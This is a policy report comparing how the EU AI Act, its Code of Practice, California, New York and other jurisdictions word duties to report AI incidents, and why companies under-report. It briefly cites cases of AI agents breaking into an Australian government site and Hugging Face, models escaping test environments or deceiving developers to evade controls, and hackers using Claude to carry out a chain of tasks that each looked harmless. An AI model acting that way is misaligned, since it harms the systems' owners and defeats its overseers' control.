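# Legal certainty and the sharing of AI incident information between countries

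## The duties to report AI incidents and how they are worded

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a power cut, a break-in or a loan refused because of an error in scoring software. Some governments now require the companies behind these systems to report the most serious incidents to a public authority, much as airlines report accidents. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models, but the harm can occur in any country. Suppose a developer in California finds that one of its AI agents (a model that acts on computers with little supervision) has got into a government website in Australia. Countries have not agreed on whether the developer must tell anyone in Australia, or on which office to tell, how soon and in how much detail. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta,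 2026) describes a similar case in 2026, in which OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government and did so by emailing an inbox meant for the general public.

Much of the existing law on reporting AI incidents is loosely worded. Companies must report "serious" incidents "without undue delay", and to some authorities only "as appropriate". People disagree about whether this loose wording leads companies and officials to withhold information, and whether tighter wording would lead them to share more.

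### The six parts of a reporting duty

A complete reporting duty has six parts. The trigger is the event that activates the duty. The reporting clock is the time allowed for a report and the moment that time starts. The addressee is the authority that must receive the report. The content is what the report must contain. The protection is a legal limit on how anyone may use the report against the company that made it. The penalty is what the company faces for reporting late or not at all.

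The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, combines most of these features. A company that becomes aware of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify a named national regulator, must supply the facts the law lists, and can be fined if it fails to report.

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that nobody can enforce a reporting duty in practice if it lacks any one of four parts: trigger, clock, addressee and penalty. Content and protection also belong on the list, because they determine what a company gives up by reporting.

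Any part of a reporting duty can be worded tightly or loosely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of looseness in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. The word "vehicle" has a settled core and an uncertain edge, and drafters can never remove all the uncertainty because they cannot foresee every case. Hart called this open texture. An open-textured duty is a legal duty whose key words leave it uncertain which cases they cover.

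Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and drivers can know before setting off whether they are going to break it. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a court decides what it means after a crash. Standards handle unforeseen cases better, but rules make planning easier because they provide more legal certainty, which is the degree to which those bound by a law can tell in advance what it requires and what follows from a breach. EU courts treat legal certainty as a general principle of law.

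A law can be exact in one part and vague in another. If it requires a report within fifteen days of becoming aware of a serious incident, the time limit is an exact rule that depends on a vague standard, the word "serious". A company that cannot tell whether its incident was serious does not know whether the fifteen days have started.

### The EU duty on general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main AI statute, contains two duties to report incidents, which share a definition. One applies to providers (developers who put AI on the market) of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The other applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

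Article 3(49) supplies the shared definition. A serious incident is any incident with an AI system, or any malfunction of one, that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
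- "serious harm to property or the environment"

The word "serious" qualifies three of the four harms, but the Act does not define it for any of them. The item on fundamental rights lacks the word, so on a literal reading one unlawful rejection by a hiring tool would count. The Act also states no limit on what counts as "indirectly" causing harm. Businesses have complained widely that this causes confusion when they try to set up compliance systems, according to DLA Piper (2025). The definition covers only harm that has happened, so it excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused reportable harm but did not.

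Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of the big models must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the Act against them, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The AI Office is the only definite recipient. The article gives providers no test for deciding when to report to national authorities as well, or to which of the 27 member states' authorities. The report must contain whatever counts as "relevant information".

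Two further uncertainties affect incidents that cross borders. First, the definition concerns an AI *system*, while Article 55 binds the maker of a *model*, and models mostly cause harm inside somebody else's product, where their maker may not see it. Second, Article 55(1)(c) does not specify where the incident must occur, so a provider whose model causes a death in Brazil could reasonably ask whether it must report the death to EU authorities. The range of models covered is also debatable. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover a model its developer never releases to the public.

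The reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Breaching the high-risk reporting duty carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. Schwab and colleagues find that the same fines apply to breaches of the Article 55(1)(c) duty.

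### Deadlines in a voluntary code

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code explaining how providers of general-purpose models can meet the Act, contains most of the numbers missing from Article 55. A developer that signs it has two days to send a first report when its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) by an outsider or by the model itself. It is ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations.

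The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's part in the incident, the developer's response, and anything the developer thinks the authorities should do. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, adds an analysis of the root cause and any patterns the developer has noticed in its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. Signatories keep the records for at least five years.

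The Code's deadlines are very precise compared with "without undue delay", but some of its wording is still vague. The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances", and the Code gives no examples of such circumstances. The level of detail must be "appropriate for the severity of the incident", and the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which adds little clarity.

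The bigger gap is probably that the reporting period starts only when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A company might know for weeks that something had broken into a customer's servers before establishing that its own model did it. Under this wording those weeks may not count, so a slow internal investigation could delay the reporting deadline.

A more basic problem with the five-day deadline is that a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. On a strict reading, a breach that leads to none of those harms is therefore not a serious incident, and the deadline never starts to run. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines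 are not binding. The question arose in practice when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act covered that incident but may not cover the next one.

Signing the Code is optional, and a provider may show compliance in other ways. In July 2026 the EU passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to the preamble of the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so following the Code does not in itself prove that a company obeyed the law. A company can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. For a signatory, the Code's deadlines are a commitment and a strong indication of what officials will expect. A developer that hasn't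 signed must rely on its lawyers' best guess about what "without undue delay" requires.

The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the Code, and providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, since reports are due in stages. The template helps companies with the content of a report, but not with deciding whether they have a serious incident.

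### The EU duty on high-risk systems

Article 73, which covers high-risk systems, sets out a much more detailed reporting procedure. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, providers must report to the market surveillance authorities (the national regulators of product safety) of the member states where the incident occurred. They must do so "immediately" after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states.

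The outer limit for reporting runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so being slow to trace the cause does not extend it. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

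The Omnibus added Article 75(1a), under which reports now generally go to the AI Office when the same company or corporate group builds both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system on top of it. The AI Office must then "promptly transmit the relevant information" to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated.

That is a different state from the one that receives the report under Article 73. For example, if an American company with a representative in Ireland has a hiring tool that wrongs applicants in Poland, the report goes to the Polish regulator under Article 73, but to Brussels and then Dublin under Article 75(1a). Other provisions on cooperation may well ensure that Warsaw is informed, but the reporting article itself no longer does.

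### Guidance that is still a draft

The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) that September and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

The pressure to finish the guidance has eased, because the Omnibus postponed the rules it supports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later, a few days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

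The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed provisions include the two paragraphs of Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Article 73 is therefore best read as being in force but not yet binding anyone, though a cautious provider might not want to rely on that reading.

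The search for legal certainty contributed to the delay. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, said in January 2026 that guidelines on which systems are high-risk would come late because they had to provide legal certainty, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The Omnibus's preamble also lists late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as causes, so legal certainty explains only part of the delay. Still, officials chose to postpone the duties rather than apply them while they were vague.

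The draft is the fullest official attempt to tighten Article 3(49), and it partly succeeds. Its list of health harms, which draws on the Commission's medical-device guidance, is specific enough for a compliance officer to use: a life-threatening illness, an impairment of a bodily function, a stay in hospital. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, patient records cannot be reliably restored or a substation would take years to replace. A provider that can't tell within two days whether the damage is irreversible should send an initial report. An incident counts as the cause of a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Indirect causes count too, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor, relying on it, gives the wrong treatment.

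The Commission's draft also explains one vague term with another. Its examples of a *serious* disruption include "disruption in social and economic activities", which would cover almost any outage. On fundamental rights, the draft narrows the text by making infringements reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", a condition that does not appear in Article 3(49). Yet its examples of indirect harm include a single person refused a single loan. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price, an odd measure because the same percentage applies to a cheap printer and a power station. The list of environmental harms ends in a placeholder.

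Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidelines assume one system causes one incident. They cite fuel-pricing algorithms in Germany that drove up prices by reacting to each other, with no single system at fault. They also wrongly describe the guidelines as about to become binding. Commission guidance shows how the Commission interprets the law, but only the EU's courts can settle what the law means.

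The draft's most important limit is that the Commission expressly left out Article 55. The Commission's best account of what "serious" means is therefore not addressed to the developers of the most capable models, even though they work from the same definition. Meanwhile, national authorities are filling gaps on their own. Spain's AI agency has a guide to reporting serious incidents, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes. If more agencies write their own guides, the same words could come to mean somewhat different things in, for example, Spain and Germany.

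### The American state laws

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its AI has escaped a test environment or broken into someone's computers. The existing reporting duties come from state laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". The law lists four kinds. The first is death or bodily injury resulting from outsiders gaining access to a model's weights, and the second is death or bodily injury resulting from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside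 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

This definition is narrower than Article 3(49) in almost every respect. It does not cover fundamental rights or ordinary damage to property, and it covers the failure of a power grid only if the consequences are enormous. The item on deceptive models is the exception, because it is the only trigger in either law that a model's behaviour can meet before anyone is harmed, though the phrase "materially increased" leaves a good deal to the developer's judgment.

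Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as the police. Neither duty requires them to report to foreign governments. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no fine if they fail to do so.

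New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to Fischer and Presta, they use "essentially the same definition" of what triggers a report. The shorter deadline only speeds up reports of events that meet that definition, and in Fischer and Presta's judgment no AI breakout so far has clearly done so.

The table compares the duties part by part.

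| | AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 73 | US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Serious incident" | The same, with a separate deadline for a "serious cybersecurity breach" | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Reporting clock | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | "Immediately", and at most 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the incident | California: 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois: 72 hours |
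| Addressee | AI Office; national authorities "as appropriate" | AI Office; national authorities "as applicable" | Authority of the state where the incident occurred; AI Office for some providers | State authorities; in California the Office of Emergency Services |
| Content | "Relevant information" | Seven items at first, nine by the end | No list in the article; template in draft | California: date, why the event qualifies, a short account, whether internal use was involved |
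| Protection | EU confidentiality rules | A report is no admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal | EU confidentiality rules | California keeps reports out of public-records requests |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None of its own | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |
| Legal force | Binding, enforceable since August 2026 | Voluntary | Binding, but with no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027 | California in force; New York and Illinois from 2027 |

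Suppose an American developer's agent permanently destroys a Belgian hospital's patient records, but no patient is harmed. This is very likely a serious incident under the AI Act, because hospitals count as critical infrastructure and the loss is irreversible. If the developer has signed the Code, it must report within two days of learning that its agent was responsible. Otherwise, it must report without undue delay. In California it most likely doesn't have to report, because nobody died or was injured and the damage falls far short of a billion dollars. If the hospital were in Canada, the result under California law would be the same. Canada has no duty of its own to report such incidents, and it is unclear whether Article 55 covers events outside the EU.

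### What twenty other jurisdictions require

Canada is typical. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the EU itself, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and South Korea. The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, and it leaves out the United States and China. Of its 105 records on incident reporting, 78 are cases where the researchers looked for a rule and found none. The other 27 are provisions that impose or recommend reporting. Nine of these concern providers, and three of the nine are binding and in force: Article 55(1)(c), Article 73 and Article 75(1a), all EU law. In the survey, no law in force outside the EU requires providers to report serious AI incidents.

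That finding holds for the sample, but reporting duties also exist outside it. California's duty binds developers now, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counted China alongside the EU as the two jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The survey's count also overstates the EU's duties in practice. Because there are no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027, Article 55(1)(c) is in practice the only one of the three duties that a provider can breach today, and it does not specify a number of days for reporting.

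Schwab and colleagues go too far in arguing that a duty without a stated period is fatally flawed because there is no point at which a company breaches it. If a developer waited six months to report a death, the AI Office could call the delay undue and would probably win in court. But the developer cannot know beforehand whether three weeks would be acceptable. This is a real loss of legal certainty, though a less serious defect than an unenforceable duty.

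Eight of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty to report incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany have none of their own and rely on EU law. Three of Brazil's four provisions are in a bill that has been before its legislature for more than three years. Singapore and Kenya have committed to building reporting systems, but these are not yet operating. Brazil's courts must already report incidents with generative AI within 72 hours, and Japanese public bodies have a similar duty under a procurement guideline, but in both cases one public body reports to another.

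India, Israel and South Korea send AI reports through channels they built for other purposes. India mostly uses its national cyber-incident team, CERT-In, whose guidelines set a six-hour reporting limit and now list AI-assisted exploitation as a reportable event. India also has the only binding reporting duty on private companies in force outside the EU, which requires online intermediaries to report certain offences or lose their legal immunity for what users post. Israel routes reports largely through its privacy and anti-money-laundering regimes. Its anti-money-laundering authority has told banks and others to file reports when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion.

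Korea's general AI statute binds the makers of large models but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting duty comes from voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which companies report "immediately" to their supervisor and face no stated consequence if they don't. A draft notice under the AI statute was out for consultation in the summer of 2026 and may close part of the gap.

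Using an existing reporting channel makes sense because the regulator already knows the companies and has powers over them. But the conditions that require a report usually stay the same. An AI incident that leaks no personal data, takes no service offline and involves no suspicious payment can therefore do great damage without falling under any of these duties.

Six of the 27 provisions surveyed state a period in hours or days, and three of them are EU law or the EU's Code. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only EU law carries fines. India deliberately left penalties out of two of its provisions to encourage companies to come forward. No binding provision in the sample covers near misses. The Code defines them, but developers report a near miss to the AI Office mainly when they judge that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Korea's financial guidelines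 go further, since a company should report when an incident "may occur", but they are also voluntary.

Some of these gaps appear in the American law too. According to the survey, Gomez and others compared SB 53 with the AI Act and found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold, and no way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible.

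Provision for combining related incidents is especially weak across borders. Every duty in the survey requires a single company or agency to report on what it controls itself. If the same failure appeared in three developers' models in three countries, and fell below the reporting threshold in each, no authority in the sample would be responsible for connecting the three cases.

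## Three views of what holds reports back

Most of these duties are loosely worded, but the wording may not be what keeps incidents from reaching officials. People who have worked on the question give three different explanations.

Developers and the bodies that represent them mostly blame vague rules. A company that can't tell what it must report, or what will happen to it afterwards, tells officials as little as it safely can. Some legal scholars and safety researchers worry more about precise rules. If a law lists exactly which incidents count, they argue, the list will leave out the ones nobody foresaw, and companies will find reasons why their own incident isn't on it. Some of the people who have tried longest to collect incident data think the wording is a minor issue, because however clear the law is, a company that reports a failure faces lawsuits and bad press while everyone else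 gets the benefit.

Several authors hold more than one of these views, but the views are worth distinguishing because they lead to different reforms. People who blame vagueness will want to define "serious", those who fear gaps will want to widen the conditions that trigger a report, and those who blame the consequences of reporting will want to limit how reports can be used.

### Vague duties make companies cautious

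The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is the main statement of the industry's case. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The paper distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, and the law usually requires it.

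The Forum says that information sharing depends heavily on trust. It quickly loses its value if companies fear that what they share will bring a penalty, help a competitor or end up in a lawsuit, and doubt about what the law allows them to share makes this worse. Incident reporting depends less on trust because it is mandatory, but companies still have to decide whether an event counts as an incident. If the definition is vague, each company will read it differently.

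Suppose an American developer learns that one of its agents has copied files from a Portuguese freight company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the freight company hasn't noticed. The engineers want to report it, but a lawyer must first decide whether the copying amounts to "serious harm to property", which the AI Act doesn't define. If she decides it does, the company will have stated in writing that it believes it caused serious harm, and the freight company's lawyers may one day read that statement. If she decides it doesn't and a regulator later disagrees, the company may be fined.

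Neither answer is attractive, so she asks how sensitive the files were, whether the agent kept a copy, and whether an employee told it to do this. The engineers need two weeks to find out, and "without undue delay" doesn't give her a date by which she has to stop asking. She also has to decide whether to tell the Portuguese regulator, whom the company must inform only "as appropriate", and the simplest course is to leave that to Brussels.

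Suppose a company does report an incident to the AI Office. Officials there must then work out whether they may share a report full of trade secrets with Portugal's regulator or with anyone in Washington. An official who shares a confidential report without clear authority can get into serious trouble, while one who asks the legal department first rarely does. American officials can be legally barred from sharing. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that some state laws restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of their own internal use of AI.

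Nobody in this story is hiding anything. Each person takes a defensible precaution, and the freight company still hears nothing for a month.

The Forum warns that vagueness can cause excessive sharing as well as silence. An open-ended mandate to share, it says, can flood people with low-value information that lacks context, and can still miss those who most need to know because nobody is responsible for receiving or acting on a given kind of information. Loose definitions of a reportable incident also make companies' totals hard to compare. If one company reports an event and another with the same event doesn't, the difference in their totals reflects their legal departments' decisions more than their models' behavior.

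The Forum therefore wants definitions specific enough for companies to apply consistently, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and it wants the companies that must report to help write them. It also argues that deadlines shouldn't assume a company already knows the root cause, because the first reports would then be unreliable. It thinks near misses and minor incidents mostly belong in voluntary channels, and that taking part in a sharing forum should never accidentally trigger a duty to report, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". Existing law already meets some of these requests. A provider can send the EU an incomplete first report, and near misses fall almost entirely outside the binding duties.

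The Frontier Model Forum cites its own experience as evidence. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The agreement limits what recipients may do with the information, and the Forum built legal arrangements around it to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum reports that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, though it doesn't describe any. This is some evidence that competitors will share under clear terms, but it isn't evidence about reporting to governments, which the Forum told a US government workshop it plays no part in. Because the agreement both made the terms clear and limited the use of the information, nobody can tell which of the two led members to share.

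One objection is that the companies asking for precise definitions are the ones the definitions will bind. They have good reason to prefer a short list of reportable incidents, and they can present that preference as a request for clarity. If the AI Office let developers help define "serious", the definition might well cover few of their incidents.

The reply is that precise wording can still be broad. "Report every case in which your model gets into a computer without the owner's permission" is about as exact as a legal duty can be, and it covers far more than California's list does. The argument for clarity also has support outside the industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics and policy researchers led at the request of the state's governor, recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms because this makes reporting more consistent and more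 complete. So regulators can accept the Forum's point about clarity and still refuse its members a veto over the scope. They would have to be fairly firm, since the companies will press for both together.

### Precise lists miss what nobody foresaw

Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, asked whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under American state laws. Three of the four items in the definition that California, New York and Illinois share require actual harm, and the break-in had caused no injuries and little financial damage. The fourth, on deceptive models, applies only if all its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena think one could argue that the agents deceived their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. It is harder to show that the break-in demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and they conclude that the duty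 to report arguably didn't apply.

Their deeper complaint is that it takes an investigation to find out whether a model was deceiving anyone, or whether its behaviour points to a greater risk of catastrophe, and a reporting duty is supposed to start that investigation and get its results to officials. If the duty applies only once the company has established the answers, then the more puzzling an incident is, the weaker the duty to report it.

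A list also gives companies thresholds to dispute. In the first days after a large failure, nobody knows whether the damage will pass California's billion-dollar mark, and the company makes the estimate. A company can also stay under a threshold by how it counts incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists two questions as unsolved: when one AI incident ends and the next begins, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the same fault seriously injures 30 people in March and 30 more in May, a company that counts two incidents never reaches California's threshold of more than 50.

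In January 2026, Fernández Ashman and colleagues made this kind of argument against the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk systems. They mention the German fuel-pricing algorithms and reports of something similar among the largest online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. They object that the draft treats an incident as a single occurrence, and cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and nearly a trillion dollars of market value was lost within minutes. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which state-linked hackers had its model Claude carry out a series of tasks that each looked harmless.

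The draft's text only partly supports the criticism. The draft counts a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. When two pricing programs drive each other's prices up, both meet this test, because prices would have stayed put if either were absent. With twenty programs, removing any one might change nothing, in which case none meets the test, even though together they caused all the harm. This gap appears when many systems interact, which will be more common as companies use more agents.

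In the fuel example, the higher price at the pump also probably falls outside Article 3(49), whoever caused it, and no guidance can change that. It isn't a death, a broken power grid or serious harm to property, and calling it a breach of fundamental-rights law is a stretch. The Claude example is weaker as a criticism of this guidance, because Article 73 binds the providers of high-risk systems, and Claude is a general-purpose model whose maker reports under Article 55.

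Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to explicitly name cumulative harms and harms from interacting systems. They also want it to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report these harms, because each provider may see only part of the event. Like the developers, they complain that gaps in the guidance create legal ambiguity.

The theoretical case for looser wording comes from economics. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between the two as a question of who works out what the law requires, and when. Lawmakers do this work once, in advance, when they write a rule, but with a standard they leave it to everyone who has to act and later to the judge. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to use than standards.

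This gives a simple test. Let D be the extra cost of drafting a rule instead of a standard, s the saving in legal advice and court time each time somebody applies the law, and n the number of times they apply it. The rule is the cheaper choice when

n × s > D

Suppose, using invented figures, that a detailed list of reportable incidents costs €2 million more to draft than the single word "serious" and saves €50,000 in lawyers' time per incident. The list pays for itself after 40 incidents. A detailed rule is easily worth drafting for speed limits, which drivers encounter millions of times a day, but not for a kind of event that happens twice in a decade. Variety also weakens the case for detailed rules, because forty incidents of forty different kinds may need forty rules.

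Among AI incidents, wrongly refused loans are common and similar enough to be worth a rule. The attack on Hugging Face was much less predictable. Arnold and Llerena describe it as the first known cyber incident that unreleased AI systems carried out by themselves, and a legislator trying to describe such an attack in 2024 would have been guessing. The incidents that governments most want to hear about are often rare and unfamiliar like this one, and Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for them.

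But the same article contains the best objection to relying on standards here. Kaplow also argues that when people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that gets its content only after they act. Under a reporting duty, people must act within days. A court ruling on what "serious" meant in July 2026 might arrive in 2030, too late to help the lawyer with the Portuguese files. If the events are rare, courts may never rule at all, leaving the standard without content.

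Arnold and Llerena reply that legislators should give a regulator the power to make rules, so that it can define the trigger and revise it as new kinds of incident appear, without anyone waiting for a court. They would also make the trigger wider when the report demands less. The present state laws ask for little more than a date and a short summary, so a wide trigger would mean little extra work for companies, even if some reports proved unnecessary. It would cover anything unexpected, anything that points to advanced capabilities in fields like biology or hacking, and any failure of security. Legislators could keep the narrow list for the more demanding disclosures.

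This is a good answer if the first notice places little burden on developers, but many would say that the hour spent writing it is not the main burden.

### The reporter pays and everyone else benefits

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, call the sharing of AI incidents "a classic collective action problem". A developer that discloses its failures damages its reputation, and it can't trust its competitors to disclose theirs.

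In another example with invented numbers, six developers have one incident each. A developer that publishes its incident loses 10 through bad press and legal risk, and each of the other five gains 3 because it can avoid the same mistake. If all six publish, each gains 15 and loses 10, so each is 5 better off than if nobody had published. But whatever the others do, a developer is 10 better off not publishing, so nobody publishes. A clearer definition of "incident" would not change this result.

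*Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) looks back on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. McGregor, who has spent eight years cataloguing AI incidents, founded it expecting that companies and governments would collect and share incident data of their own. That has not happened in the way McGregor hoped, and for companies the explanation is mainly legal. Anyone who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and a catalogue of AI incidents is a list of harms. In American lawsuits each side can also make the other hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. An honest internal account of what went wrong and why would be very useful to a company's engineers, and just as useful to opposing lawyers.

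These worries became more concrete in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About two thousand other lawsuits were waiting on the result, and McGregor expects courts to treat AI systems the same way, as products that can be defective. Companies still collect complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models. McGregor calls these "incident analogues" because they serve some of the purposes of incident records without using the word "harm".

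*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, argues that after a failure, both the company and its insurer may prefer to send in lawyers rather than safety engineers, because lawyers limit liability. Companies then bury the findings of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. The study reports evidence of this in cyber insurance and finds no reason to think AI will be different.

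People who hold this view therefore expect companies to resist even a perfectly clear duty. A law can set an exact deadline, but the deadline runs only from when the company becomes aware of an incident, and a company whose lawyers discourage investigation becomes aware late or never. Arnold and Llerena identify a similar problem with duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. Unless the law sets minimum standards for the assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Companies can also meet every legal requirement with reports that contain almost no information.

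Factors other than liability also discourage reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, warns that companies will under-report if they fear exposing their intellectual property, and compares this with the lack of verification under the treaty that bans biological weapons. The purpose of a reporting system can also discourage reports. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines. They found that few reporting systems both teach lessons and hold companies to account, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. A voluntary system that sends reports straight to a regulator won't work if the people reporting expect fines.

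One objection is that laws exist to solve this kind of problem. If the law makes all six developers publish, all six are better off, and none suffers for being the only honest one. Avin and colleagues suggest a legal requirement as one solution. Regulators can only enforce a requirement if they can say what it requires, so its wording still matters.

Others reply that a duty on everyone removes only one deterrent, the fear that competitors will stay quiet. Plaintiffs' lawyers can use a compulsory report as easily as a voluntary one unless the law stops them. A regulator also cannot punish a company for hiding an incident that the regulator never hears about, and a developer's own systems often hold the only evidence. People who take this view therefore put most of their effort into making reports less dangerous to the company that sends them.

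Avin and colleagues suggest anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party until a legal requirement arrives. That might work for a report about a chatbot giving bad medical advice, because there are many such chatbots. It would work badly for a report about an agent escaping from an unreleased frontier model's test environment, because only a handful of companies could have sent it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that reports describe the dangerous behaviour without the model's architecture, training methods or data, and that developers commit jointly and in advance to reporting. The joint commitment is a clever idea, because a company that signs before anything has gone wrong doesn't yet know whether it will be the one harmed by reporting. But the commitment is voluntary, so a company can leave when it has an incident to report.

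McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This would make each company's products safer, but it would leave the other five developers and every government with nothing to learn from. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, since officials have decades of practice in collecting data on software vulnerabilities and companies resist this less than a public record of harms.

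### Where the views disagree

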